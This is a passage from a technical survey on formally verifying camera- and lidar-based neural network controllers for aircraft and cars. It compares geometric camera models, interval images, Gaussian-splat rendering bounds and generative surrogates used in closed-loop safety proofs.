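Some landing systems need the aircraft's pose, meaning its position and orientation, rather than a box. A network can mark key points in the image, such as the corners of the runway, and a geometric calculation then finds the camera pose from their positions. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) starts from the pose error the system can tolerate and converts the problem into one that standard classifier verifiers can solve. The conversion allots a share of the error to each key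 point independently, which makes the test stricter than necessary.

For example, a runway 45 metres wide appears 30 pixels wide from 1,500 metres away if the focal length is 1,000 pixels. If the distance estimate is allowed to be off by 50 metres, the width can be off by about one pixel, which allows each corner an error of half a pixel. An image change that shifts both corners one pixel to the right exceeds this limit, even though the width and the estimated distance stay the same and the estimated sideways position changes by only 1.5 metres. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) therefore verifies all key points jointly.

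### Larger networks and attention layers

α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP again in 2026, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The people who propose the problems choose networks and time limits that tools have some chance of handling, so the high score is weak evidence that verification is nearly solved.

Ladner and colleagues also report results for a more demanding set, with 10,000 images for each of six image classifiers. With 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of the 60,000 checks unfinished. For pixel changes of 2/255, a wider version of the same network was more accurate on unaltered images (85 per cent, compared with 84), but more of its checks were unfinished (14 per cent, compared with 7) and fewer images were certified (60 per cent, compared with 66).

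The number of weights is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. One competition network has 138 million weights and takes 150,528 input values, but some of its 18 problems allow only a single pixel to change. The two vision transformers in the competition have only 68,000 to 76,000 weights. Transformers use attention layers, which are hard to bound, so the proposers reduced these networks to two or three layers with three attention units ("heads") each. The two transformers classify about 60 per cent of unaltered 32×32 images correctly.

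A convolutional layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, whereas an attention layer calculates its weights from the image. It divides the image into patches and scores every patch against every other by multiplying two quantities that both depend on the image. It then uses exponentials and a division to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the contents of the patches with those weights. Unlike ReLU, these operations do not become linear when the software splits them into two cases.

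Interval arithmetic also ignores the fact that the weights sum to 1. Suppose two patches both contain the value 10 and have weights a and 1 − a, with a between 0.4 and 0.6. Their weighted average is always 10, but interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent and gives a range of 8 to 12. Later layers widen that range. The number of scores grows with the square of the number of patches, from 256 per head for 16 patches to 38,416 for the 196 patches of a 224×224 image with 16-pixel patches. A closed-loop proof may have to repeat this computation for every cell of the state grid.

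### A classifier in place of the input description

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng et al., 2019) addresses both the size of the network and the missing input description. It studies a network that Audi developed to turn a camera image into the next waypoint and orientation for a car. One requirement was that the network should never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. People label images as showing such a road or not, which replaces a definition in pixels.

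Cheng and colleagues use these labels to train a small classifier, called an input property characterizer. Its input is z, the list of values in one of the perception network's last layers. The remaining layers compute the waypoint from z. The verifier searches for a z that the characterizer classifies as "bends to the right" but for which the output steers far left. If there is none, the property holds for every image that the characterizer classifies as a right-hand bend. The verifier never has to handle the pixels or the earlier layers.

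The proof requires bounds on the possible values of z. Bounds calculated from all possible pixel values always led to counterexamples that looked nothing like a road, so Cheng and colleagues instead record the range of each value in z over the training images, and sometimes the range of the difference between neighbouring values. The proof covers only values of z within these ranges, so a monitor checks every new z while the car is driving and raises a warning if it falls outside them.

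The car cannot check the characterizer's answers in the same way. If the characterizer wrongly reports a right-hand bend, the proof covers an extra image, which at worst makes the proof fail unnecessarily. If it misses a right-hand bend, the proof omits that image, and the network may steer far left even though the verifier found no error. Cheng and colleagues conclude that an imperfect characterizer reduces the proof to a statistical guarantee. Even if the characterizer missed only one image in a thousand, with a camera taking 20 images per second it would miss one every 50 seconds on average on a long right-hand bend. The misses could also come in succession, because consecutive images of a bend look alike.

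Using training images from one section of the German A9 motorway, they proved that Audi's network would not suggest steering far left on a right-hand bend, provided that z stayed within the recorded ranges and the characterizer was correct. They could not prove that it would never suggest driving straight on, and suspect that the network was the cause. For other requirements they could not build a usable characterizer. The one for detecting traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. Their explanation is that a network trained to output a waypoint discards information irrelevant to that output, so its last layers may no longer contain information about the other cars.

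## Computing the sensor reading from geometry

A closed-loop proof needs the images that the camera would record at every state the vehicle might reach. One way to obtain them is to describe the scene and the camera with equations. These equations serve as a perception surrogate, a mathematical model that computes sensor readings from the state and replaces the real sensor h in the proof.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) note in *NNLander-VeriF* that computer vision researchers studied these equations long before they turned to learning from data. High-performing vision systems proved difficult to build on geometry, but Santa Cruz and Shoukry argue that geometry can still help to verify systems built in other ways.

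### One point on a runway

In a pinhole camera, an idealised camera without a lens, every ray of light passes through a single point. Suppose that such a camera looks horizontally along a runway from a height H, and that a point on the ground lies a distance Z ahead and a distance X to the right. In the image, that point appears

u = fX/Z pixels to the right of the centre and v = fH/Z pixels below it,

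where f is the focal length in pixels. Let f be 1,000, the height 100 metres and the runway 40 metres wide, with the aircraft above the centreline. A point on the right-hand edge 1,000 metres ahead then appears 20 pixels to the right of the centre and 100 pixels below it.

If the aircraft flies 100 metres forward at the same height, u rises to 22.2 pixels and v to 111.1. If it instead moves 5 metres to the right, u falls to 15 and v stays the same. Descending 10 metres reduces v to 90, while lowering the nose by one degree reduces it to about 82. A small rotation can therefore change the image more than a large change in position.

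The same formula works for ranges. If X lies between 15 and 20 metres and Z between 900 and 1,000 metres, then u lies between 15 and 22.2 pixels. For a whole cell of the state grid, the software can therefore calculate where the runway edge may appear in the image.

### A camera written as a neural network

NNLander-VeriF uses this geometry to verify a network that lands an aircraft. The scene contains only the two edges of a runway, which are lines 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long. The camera produces a 16×16 image in which each pixel is 0 or 1. The aircraft flies at a constant 25 metres per second, always in line with the runway, and the network controls only how fast the nose rises or falls. The network turns the image directly into a command, so it serves as both P and C.

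Santa Cruz and Shoukry express the camera as a second neural network and feed its output into the first. The combined network takes the aircraft's state and returns a command, so a standard verifier can work with ranges for a few state variables instead of 256 pixels. The camera network's weights are derived from the geometry, so it doesn't have to be trained.

A ReLU network can only compute piecewise linear functions, so it cannot divide by Z exactly. The paper moves the division outside the network by changing the coordinates. Instead of position and pitch, the state consists of the image positions of the two ends of a runway edge, (ζ₁, ζ₂) and (ζ₃, ζ₄), together with ζ₅ = ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃. The division then takes place in the conversion between the two sets of coordinates.

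The camera network still has to decide which pixels the edge passes through. It does so by checking whether the edge crosses any of a pixel's four sides. Two line segments cross if the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other. For a pixel corner at (a, b), the value

−ζ₁b + ζ₂a + ζ₃b − ζ₄a + ζ₅

is positive on one side of the runway edge and negative on the other. The corner's coordinates are fixed numbers, so this is a linear function of the new state. ReLU units can then compare the signs of two such values, p and q, because |p + q| is smaller than |p| + |q| only if the signs differ, and |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

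This takes 68 units per pixel for each runway edge, or almost 35,000 for the whole image. The landing network has only 256 units. Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that the camera network produces the same images as the pinhole camera. This can't be exactly true for black-and-white pixels, because the output of a ReLU network changes continuously, while a pixel jumps from 0 to 1.

The closed-loop proof divides the new coordinates into 16³ = 4,096 cubes. For each cube, it calculates the aircraft's next state from the centre and bounds how far the next state can differ if the aircraft starts elsewhere in the cube. That bound depends on how much the network's commands vary within the cube. The proof therefore first finds the largest variation that the safety requirement allows, which is 1.1 radians per second. A verifier then checks that the network stays within this limit.

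The network passed, but the requirement was modest. The aircraft had to avoid one unsafe region, at an altitude of 200 metres, and the analysis covered only 20 steps of 0.1 seconds each, or two seconds of flight. Proving that the aircraft reaches the ground with its nose level would be harder. The verifier took 76 seconds per cube on average, so all 4,096 cubes would take about three and a half days.

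The proof also applies to a network that receives line drawings. To use this network on a real aircraft, engineers would need other software to find the runway edges in a photograph and draw them. That software would have to handle worn paint, shadows and rain, so the perception problem would remain.

### Regions of identical images

The camera network is specific to one runway. *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, describes the camera and the scene separately, so the same camera model works in any scene. A scene is a list of triangles with coloured corners, the format that 3D design programs use. The vehicle is a drone that follows a road, always facing the same direction. It must reach a target region without touching any triangle.

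Habeeb and colleagues use a camera model that projects each corner of a triangle onto the image, rounds the result to a whole pixel and colours the pixels between the corners. Where triangles overlap, the nearest one determines the colour. If the camera moves so little that every corner stays in the same pixel, the image does not change. They call a set of camera positions that produce the same image an image-invariant region.

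A corner stays in pixel column k as long as k ≤ fX/Z < k + 1. Multiplying by Z gives kZ ≤ fX < (k + 1)Z, which is linear in the camera's position, so flat planes bound the region of positions that satisfy it. Within that region, the perception network receives the same image and gives the same command. The software runs the network once per region and doesn't need to bound its output, so the size of the network hardly matters. The region then moves as a block to its next position, where the software divides it into new invariant regions.

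The difficulty is the number of regions. The example camera has a 35-millimetre focal length and produces images 1,920 pixels wide, so f, the focal length in pixels, is about 2,680. A corner 10 metres away moves into the next pixel each time the camera moves 3.7 millimetres sideways. With 100 corners at that distance, moving the camera one metre sideways can produce almost 27,000 different images, and the camera can also move up, down and forwards.

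Habeeb and colleagues report that their basic algorithm works in scenes of around 100 triangles, and that a version with coarser regions handles complex scenes better. According to Mitra and colleagues, the experiments used scenes with up to 800 triangle edges, and the largest took about an hour.

### Interval images

In the follow-up *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues describe the invariant regions of complex scenes as intractable. They instead calculate one interval image for a whole region of positions, which gives each pixel a lowest and highest value for red, green and blue. These ranges cover every image the camera can record from the region.

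An interval image is a box in the space of pixel values, so, like the box around the toy camera's images, it can include a picture with an object missing. Whether it does depends on the size of the region. A white post 2 centimetres wide and 10 metres away is about 5 pixels wide in the example camera's image. If the camera can be anywhere within a 10-centimetre range, the post can appear anywhere in a strip of about 32 pixels. No pixel is white from every position, so the post can be missing from a picture in the box. Within a 1-centimetre range, the post moves by less than 3 pixels, so its middle stays white in every picture in the box.

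The algorithm therefore starts with large regions and divides them only where necessary. A standard verifier finds all the directions the network might choose for the interval image, and the algorithm follows each of them. If a path hits a triangle, the algorithm traces the collision back to the positions it came from and calculates a new interval image for only those positions. It discards the path if the network would not choose that direction there, and divides the positions further if several directions are still possible.

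With this method, Habeeb and colleagues could prove safety and find collisions in scenes with tens of thousands of edges. But unlike the earlier method, it requires a perception network small enough for a verifier to bound its output over a box of images.

### Lidar beams and flat walls

In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) study a robot whose neural network receives lidar scans instead of camera images. They calculate the starting positions from which the robot is certain to avoid flat-sided obstacles.

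Flat walls make the sensor equations simple. If the robot always faces the same way, a beam's reading is a linear function of the robot's position as long as the beam hits the same wall. For a beam at 60 degrees from the perpendicular, moving the robot 10 centimetres closer to the wall reduces the reading by 20 centimetres. When the robot passes the end of the wall, the reading may jump to 20 metres because the beam hits something else.

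It is therefore natural for a proof to divide the floor into regions where each beam always hits the same wall. Camera images are identical throughout an invariant region. Lidar readings vary within these regions, but they vary linearly, so a single network layer can reproduce them exactly. There are also relatively few regions. For each beam and each obstacle corner, the positions from which the beam hits the corner lie on a straight line. With 20 beams and 10 corners, there are 200 lines, which divide the floor into at most 20,101 regions.

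If the robot can turn, the readings also depend on the cosine of its heading, and the relationship is no longer linear. The equations also assume that every beam returns.

### A simulator as the specification

Driving simulators already contain equations for far richer scenes. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, propose including the simulator itself in the proof. If g is the simulator, the requirement is

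|P(g(s, ξ)) − s| ≤ ε for every s and ξ that the simulator accepts.

Computing the sensor reading from geometry also solves the problem that an image alone doesn't determine the correct output. The simulator receives the positions of all pedestrians before it draws them, so the correct output is known for every image. A pedestrian is whatever the simulator draws as one, so nobody has to define pedestrians in pixels. Engineers could prove the requirement for the perception network once and then combine the network with different driving rules for different countries.

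If a lorry hides a pedestrian, no network can recover the pedestrian's position from the image, so the requirement is impossible to meet if taken literally. Girard-Satabin and colleagues let engineers leave out parameters that do not matter, such as decorative details, but a hidden pedestrian does matter. The specification would therefore have to state when an object is visible enough to count.

The test case is much simpler than a driving simulator. A short program draws white pixels, which represent obstacles, on a black square. The network must tell the vehicle to change direction if and only if at least one white pixel is in the lower half. The abstract claims a formal proof, but the experiments section contains no results and says they will appear in a later version.

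Even a successful proof would have avoided the main difficulty, which is describing a realistic simulator. In this example, every black-and-white picture is valid, so the simulator reduces to the rule that each pixel is 0 or 1. Girard-Satabin and colleagues' tool translates neural networks into logical formulas, but not simulators, and they expect a realistic simulator to be difficult to describe in enough detail for a proof.

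### Scenes learned from photographs

*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) carries out such a translation for one type of realistic scene, the Gaussian splat, which represents a place as hundreds of thousands of coloured, partly transparent blobs. A program fits the blobs to ordinary photographs of the place and can then draw it from camera positions where no photograph was taken.

To draw a pixel, the renderer computes how strongly each blob covers it and adds up the blobs' colours, each dimmed by the blobs in front. Li and colleagues replace each of these operations with lower and upper bounds that hold for a whole range of camera positions and directions. This again gives a range for each pixel, and they prove that it contains every value the renderer's equations can produce for those positions and directions.

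When the blobs are sorted by distance, their order can change as the camera moves. If several blobs could be in front, a simple calculation may count all of them at full strength, which pushes the upper limit on the pixel's colour towards white. Li and colleagues instead compare the blobs in pairs to determine which is in front. In an example with three blobs, this lowers the upper limit for red at one pixel from 0.653 to 0.575. The highest value they found by sampling was 0.574.

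Long, thin blobs cause a different problem. The calculation inverts a matrix that describes each blob's shape, and for a thin blob, a tiny uncertainty in the matrix becomes a large one in the inverse. In one case, a matrix entry between 0.316 and 0.320 led to an entry between 38 and 52 in the inverse. Refitting the scene with a penalty on thin blobs made the limits much tighter.

The table compares the calculated pixel ranges with those found by drawing the scene from random camera poses. At a width of 100 per cent, every pixel could be anything from black to white.

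| Scene | Blobs | Camera range, in the scene's units | Image | Time | Average width, calculated | Average width, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine trees | 113,368 | ±2 along one axis | 72×72 | 4 min | 16% | 3% |
| Toy bulldozer | 56,989 | ±0.1 | 80×80 | 45 min | 49% | 18% |
| Airport | 878,217 | ±0.5 | 160×160 | 20 min | 37% | 4% |
| Airport | 878,217 | rotation of ±0.06° | 160×160 | 20 min | 23% | 1% |
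| Tree stump | 751,333 | ±0.002 | 200×200 | 10 min | 7% | under 1% |

Sampling can miss extreme values, so the exact widths lie between the two columns. But the gap for the airport is large, and a network that is reliable on every real view could easily fail on the extra images. Dividing the camera range into smaller pieces reduces the widths, but slowly. For a wider range in the pine-tree scene, using 200 pieces instead of 100 reduced the average width from 27 to 24 per cent and increased the time from 48 to 82 minutes.

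Compared with the earlier method, which computes interval images of triangle scenes, this method was about twice as fast in one scene and about 14 times as fast in others. It also handles camera rotation, which the earlier method does not, but its average pixel ranges were wider for larger camera movements.

Li and colleagues leave closed-loop verification to future work. Each of their 49×49-pixel images took roughly 100 seconds to compute when only the camera's position varied, so computing one for each of the 16,384 cells in the taxiing grid would take about 19 days on the same hardware. Engineers could reuse the images for every network they check in that scene, but the verifier would still have to pass each image through the network.

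Splats look far more like photographs than two lines on an empty background do, but they are harder to check. An engineer can measure a runway's width and compare it with the number in the equations, but nobody can check 878,217 blobs one by one. The soundness proof also does not bound how far the splat scene may differ from the real place.

### Light, weather and sensor faults

In the landing scene and the triangle scenes, each state produces exactly one image. These models in effect fix the environment factors ξ at a single value, so they leave out changes in light and weather, as well as the temporary sensor faults that Păsăreanu and colleagues mention.

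Engineers can easily add some environment factors. They can replace fixed values for the runway width, such as 40 metres, and the focal length with ranges. A 1 per cent error in focal length shifts a point that is 100 pixels from the centre by one pixel. Li and colleagues vary the colour, position and transparency of the blobs that make up two trees. Shadows can be computed from the sun's direction, but dividing its height and compass direction into ten intervals each would turn the 16,384 cells of the taxiing grid into more than 1.6 million. Glare, worn paint and water on the lens have no short formula.

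People can examine the assumptions in a geometric model. If a proof assumes a certain runway, focal length and camera height, engineers can measure all three and check whether the edges in a real photograph appear where the equations put them. But the photograph contains much more than the edges, and the network may respond to any of it.

Habeeb and colleagues defend synthetic scenes with track tests, in which 93.3 per cent of the behaviours that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. This supports using simulation to find faults and gain confidence. In the other 6.7 per cent, the simulated vehicle was safe but the real one was not, which is a serious problem for a safety proof.

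## Training a generative model to replace the camera

A generative model is a neural network that produces new images resembling its training images. Given enough pictures of worn paint or glare, it can learn to reproduce them without a formula. If the network takes a state as input and generates the image the camera would record in that state, it can serve as a perception surrogate in place of geometric equations.

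### Realistic images fill a small part of pixel space

Nearly all combinations of pixel values look like noise. The toy camera's few valid rows differ only in the position of the line. If the line could also lie between two pixels and partly brighten both, the valid rows would form a continuous curve through the 16-dimensional space of pixel values. Mathematicians call such a curve a manifold, a term that also covers surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts.

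Generative surrogates rely on the idea that realistic images also lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. In the taxiing simulator, three numbers (sideways position, heading and distance along the runway) determine almost everything in the image. The images should therefore form a roughly three-dimensional manifold in a 128-dimensional space.

A generator g(s, z) is a network that maps the state s and a few latents z to points on this manifold. The latents are extra numbers that account for differences between images taken at the same state. When the generator feeds the perception network and the controller, the command is C(P(g(s, z))). In the taxiing example, this is a function of four numbers instead of 128 pixels, so Katz and colleagues can use verification methods developed for controllers that receive the state directly.

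The specification changes too. Nobody can define every image of a car 5 metres ahead, but, as Cai and colleagues point out, the images that one particular generator can produce for a distance of 5 metres are a precise set. A proof about that set would carry over to the camera if, at every state s,

{ h(s, ξ) : ξ ∈ Ξ } ⊆ { g(s, z) : z ∈ Z },

where Z is the allowed range of the latents. In words, the generator would have to be able to produce every image that the camera can. Extra images only make the proof harder, but a missing image leaves a hole in it, because the network might misread exactly that one.

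The condition almost never holds exactly. With two latent variables, the generator can produce at most a two-dimensional set of images at each state, and changing one pixel by one brightness level usually produces an image outside that set. Researchers therefore ask how close the generated images come to the recorded ones.

### A generator for 200 metres of runway

Later work builds on the surrogate that Katz and colleagues trained for the taxiing example. They took 10,000 images in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, on a 200-metre stretch that begins about 300 metres down a runway at Grant County International Airport. They spread the positions and headings evenly over the whole state grid. They then shrank each image to 8×16 grey pixels and shifted its brightness so that the average pixel value was 0.5. This shift removes uniform changes in brightness before the image reaches the network,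 but not uneven ones such as a shadow across half the runway.

They used a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks. The generator g turns a state and random latents into an image. The discriminator D receives an image and a state and outputs the probability that the image comes from the training set. Training pushes D towards 1 for training images and towards 0 for generated ones. At the same time, it adjusts g to minimise the average of

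log(1 − D(g(s, z), s)),

which falls as D gives the generated images higher probabilities. Because D also receives the state, a convincing runway drawn from the wrong position should get a low score.

The two latents are random numbers between −1 and 1 with no assigned meaning. Katz and colleagues intended them to capture the effect of the aircraft's distance along the runway, such as whether a centreline dash is in view.

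The generator has 2.76 million parameters and uses convolutional layers, but most verification tools required fully connected layers with ReLU units. Katz and colleagues therefore tried two ways of training a smaller network, which had four hidden layers of 256 units and about 232,000 parameters. They trained one version against the discriminator, as they had the large generator. It suffered from mode collapse, a common failure in which a GAN produces only a few kinds of image that the discriminator accepts, and seemed to draw only the gaps between the centreline dashes.

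The other version was trained to produce the same image as the large generator for the same state and latents, with a small bonus for a high score from the discriminator. This process, called distillation, gave images that closely matched the simulator's, and Katz and colleagues used the distilled network in their proof. They also compared the perception network's errors on simulator images and generated ones, and found similar distributions. When they simulated runs from nine starting positions with each kind of image, the paths looked alike.

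Mode collapse is dangerous because a closed-loop proof does not reveal it. If the generator never draws a dash, the verifier has fewer images to cover and usually finds a narrower range of steering commands, so the loop looks safer than it would with a better generator.

### Cutting the range of the latents

The first verification results showed that even the distilled generator often produced images with artefacts when the latents were near the edges of their range. Katz and colleagues therefore restricted both latents to values between −0.8 and 0.8, which removes 36 per cent of the square they were drawn from during training.

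The guarantee then covers only the images that the generator makes from the remaining 64 per cent. The cut removed only false alarms if the excluded images were all artefacts, but if some were rare, realistic views, such as a dash just leaving the picture, the proof no longer covers them. Nobody can tell which from the number 0.8, because the latents have no units and the number does not correspond to a section of runway or a time of day that an inspector could check.

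It also matters when the range is narrowed, because an engineer who narrows it until a proof succeeds has changed the claim without changing the aircraft. Katz and colleagues had a better reason for narrowing it, the visible artefacts, and they report that doing so did not significantly worsen the generator's match with the training images.

The latent range is far narrower in the braking example, where the surrogate of Cai and colleagues has four latents, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If training had drawn them evenly from −1 to 1, as in the taxiing example, all four would have fallen within this range about once in 100 million draws. The proof therefore covers very little of the variation the latents could express. Cai and colleagues list wider latent ranges among the extensions that require more scalable verification.

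### Recall: how close the generator comes to its training images

To measure how much of the camera's output the generator captures, Katz and colleagues compute a distance for every training image oᵢ, taken at state sᵢ:

dᵢ = min ‖g(sᵢ, z) − oᵢ‖ over all allowed z.

The distance dᵢ is the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences) from training image i to the nearest image the generator can make. A verification tool finds this minimum, so the result does not depend on trying enough random latents. Recall at a limit r is the share of training images with dᵢ ≤ r. A distance of 1 could mean that one pixel is black instead of white, or that all 128 pixels are off by about 9 per cent of the full range.

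The metric clearly separated the two small generators. The distilled network's worst image, from near the edge of the state grid, had the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. The collapsed network's worst image was missing large parts of a dash.

Recall is useful for choosing between generators trained on the same data, but a good score does not show that the generator covers conditions absent from that data. The 10,000 images used to calculate the score are also the generator's training images, so a generator that had only memorised them would score perfectly. Holding some images back would expose memorisation, but those images would still show the same 200 metres of the same runway. None of the images shows a wet runway, so the score is the same whether or not the generator can produce one. Katz and colleagues explicitly assume that the training data is a representative sample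 of what the camera will record, and they leave other weather and times of day to future work.

The score also does not penalize a generator for producing images the camera could not. A generator that could produce every possible pattern of pixels would have perfect recall, but a proof based on it would fail for the same reason as a proof over all pixel values.

### Compressing images with an autoencoder

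*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) replaces the GAN with a variational autoencoder (VAE). The VAE's encoder compresses an image into a few latents, and its decoder reconstructs the image from them. Training minimises the squared difference between each image and its reconstruction, plus a penalty that keeps the latents close to a chosen probability distribution, here a mixture of bell curves. Every training image counts towards the first term, so the loss increases if the VAE leaves out the dashes on a runway. The penalty keeps the latents of similar images close together.

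The images come from the front camera of a car on a two-lane track in CARLA. The model has eight latent variables and no separate state, so the latent variables mix together the car's position, the shape of the road and the light. Parameshwaran and Wang label each image with a steering command and collect the latent vectors of images whose commands fall in one range, such as 0.02 to 0.20. They enclose these vectors in the smallest convex region that contains them and enlarge it slightly. A verifier then checks that, for every point in the region, the decoder followed by the controller gives a command in the right range.

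The region also contains all the points between the labelled latents, and the method assumes that the pictures at those points require the same kind of command. It uses only latents within two standard deviations of their mean. This limit would include 95 per cent of cases for a single latent with a bell-curve distribution, but with eight independent latents of equal spread, only about 14 per cent of cases lie that close to the centre.

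The main theorem states that the lowest command over the decoded images equals the lowest output of the combined network over the region. This is true almost by definition, and it applies only to decoded images. For recorded images, Parameshwaran and Wang assume that replacing an image with its reconstruction changes the command by at most ε, and they aim for an ε of about 1 per cent of the command. Engineers can measure this change on the images they have, but the bound must also hold for images the car has not yet recorded.

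To cover changed conditions, they train further VAEs on original images mixed with altered ones, one VAE with brightness changes of up to 0.2 and one with motion blur up to six pixels wide. The altered images form recognisable groups among the latents. The model does not take the state as input, so it cannot predict which image will follow a steering command. It can therefore be used to check single decisions but not a closed loop.

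### A world model without latents

In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) remove the latents. A world model is a network that learns to generate what a sensor would record, and theirs produces exactly one image for each state. They argue that latents exist to vary a generator's output, whereas a proof needs the exact image for each state. Nobody knows the right latent range, and a wide one can make the reachable set grow very large.

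Their training loss has two parts:

L = average of wᵢ(Îᵢ − Iᵢ)² over all pixels i + λ(u(Î) − u(I))²,

where I is the recorded image, Î the generated one and u(I) the command that the controller gives for I. The weights wᵢ are larger for dark pixels, because the important objects in these images are darker than the background. The second part penalises a generated image that leads to a different command, even if it looks right. A blurred horizon costs little if the controller ignores it. With λ = 0.001, this part supplements the pixel comparison and does not replace it.

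Geng and colleagues tested the model on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a weak car up a hill and swinging a pendulum. For each task, they trained it on 10,000 state-image pairs, with images of 96×96 pixels. Then they ran the loop twice from the same starting state, once with the task's own images and once with generated ones, and recorded the largest difference between the two paths at any time. The table gives a bound that should contain this difference in 95 per cent of runs. Each figure is a sum over state variables with different units, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

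| Surrogate | Pole on a cart | Car on a hill | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN with latents | 1.472 | 0.054 | 0.358 |
| World model, pixel loss only | 0.111 | 0.029 | 0.054 |
| World model, pixel and command loss | 0.093 | 0.022 | 0.049 |

Most of the improvement comes from the change of model. The command loss reduces the bound by a further 9 to 24 per cent, but it optimises the surrogate for one particular controller. If engineers retrain the controller, they have to retrain the surrogate too or accept that it was optimised for the old controller.

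These tasks suit a model without latents because the state determines every pixel, which is not true on a runway. Suppose a centreline dash is in view in half of the images taken at a given position and heading. The single image with the smallest average squared error then shows a dash at half brightness, which the camera never records. A revised version of the paper, which adds a braking task, reports image errors 3 to 17 times smaller than the GAN's, but acknowledges that the model may perform poorly with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in light.

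### Latents with a physical meaning

Akinwande and colleagues keep the latents but define them in physical units. In the braking example, the only latent in their colour-image model is the sun's height above the horizon, from 0 to 90 degrees. An engineer can look up whether this range covers a given place and time, and can also see which conditions the proof leaves out, such as night, rain, fog and a dirty lens.

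The model was trained on 13,056 images from 240 simulated drives in CARLA, with the sun at a fixed height during each drive. The simulator supplies the sun's height with each image, so the network can learn to reproduce the image from the state and the sun's height without a discriminator. Training takes about 30 seconds on a single graphics processor. The loss does not depend on the controller.

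The first layer turns the state into a coarse 4×4 picture with 32 channels, and three more layers double its resolution until it reaches 32×32. The latents enter only near the end, where each channel h becomes

(1 + γ(z))h + β(z).

Here γ and β are linear functions of the latents, and every pixel in a channel receives the same scaling and shift, so the state determines where the obstacle appears and the latents change only how it looks. Akinwande and colleagues chose these operations because standard verifiers can bound them. They avoided some common kinds of normalisation because dividing by a quantity that depends on the input leads to loose bounds.

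This design handles changes in overall light better than changes that move something in the picture. The latents can only strengthen, weaken or tint patterns that the state has already placed, so they can't lengthen a tree's shadow as the sun sinks.

### Comparing the surrogates

Akinwande and colleagues compared their models with the GANs on images kept out of their own training data. They measured root mean square error (RMSE), which is a typical pixel error on a scale from 0 to 1, and structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in 7×7-pixel windows and equals 1 for identical images.

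| Task | Surrogate | Parameters | RMSE | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN before distillation | 2.76 million | 0.041 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | GAN after distillation | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | world model, smallest | 50,000 | 0.037 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | world model, largest | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | world model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
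| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | world model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The taxiing result is more convincing because the world models reproduced the test images better than the distilled GAN did, even though the GAN's training data included those images. The smallest world model did so with less than a quarter of the GAN's parameters.

The braking comparison is less even. The world models' training loss includes structural similarity, so they were bound to do well on that measure. On the grey images, structural similarity rises from 0.449 to 0.713, but the RMSE falls by only about 10 per cent. The colour world model also received the correct sun height for each test image, while the GANs generated every image with their latents set to the middle of the range. Cai and colleagues did not publish their training images, which may have shown different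 scenes or lighting. Akinwande and colleagues observe that the GANs get the average brightness roughly right but lose the structure of the scene, which could be partly due to a difference in training data.

Outperforming a GAN is also a modest standard. An RMSE of 0.167 is about 43 of 255 brightness levels. Even the best taxiing model, at 0.032, has a typical pixel error larger than 0.028, the limit on pixel changes within which Julian and colleagues' search found alterations that took the aircraft off the taxiway. A generator's errors may be less harmful than alterations chosen by a search, but small pixel errors alone are no reason to expect the controller to steer as it would with real images.

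### No proof that a surrogate covers its camera

A guarantee proved with the generator would extend to the camera if the generator could produce every image the camera can, but none of these papers proves that it can. Akinwande and colleagues write that no formal guarantee relates their surrogate to the camera it replaces, and Cai and colleagues write that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world. The cameras in these studies are simulated, in X-Plane, CARLA or a set of simple control tasks, so even a proof would only relate the surrogate to a simulator. A proof for a real camera would require a description of every image it can produce, and researchers trained surrogates because they lacked that description.

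A safety margin could help in principle. If every camera image were within r of a generated one at every pixel, the verifier could check all images within r of each generated image. Katz and colleagues plan to combine their generator with pixel noise. But r would have to hold for images that nobody has recorded, and it would have to be large. For the colour braking model, an RMSE of 0.118 means that some pixels differ by at least 30 brightness levels from the image generated for the correct distance and sun height. Verifiers could certify only a minority of test images even when the margin was 8 levels.

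Geng and colleagues statistically compare paths instead of images. From each of a set of randomly chosen states, they run the loop once with the task's own images and once with generated ones, and record the largest difference between the two paths. With 99 such pairs of runs, the 95th smallest of these differences bounds the difference for a new pair with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Enlarging the surrogate's reachable set by this bound gives a probabilistic guarantee for the original loop.

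The theorem holds for starting states drawn at random from the same distribution, so it allows some of them to fail. It also assumes that the images come from the same source as before. If the light changes, the 99 runs have to be repeated. The revised version of the paper no longer includes this step. Its certificates apply only to the loop with the surrogate, and it leaves transfer to the real system for future work.

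## Proving the loop safe with a generated camera

Katz and colleagues joined their generator to the perception network, forming a single network that maps the state and the two latents to the estimates p̂ and θ̂. They used it to prove that, for every image the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and returns to the area around the centreline.

### The taxiing proof

The proof uses the grid of 16,384 cells and the range of steering commands in each. To find the lower end of that range, a verifier minimises

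−0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂

over the cell and the allowed latents, splitting the four input ranges until it knows the minimum to within 0.0001. It finds the upper end in the same way. The range determines the cell's successors, meaning all the cells the aircraft might be in one step later.

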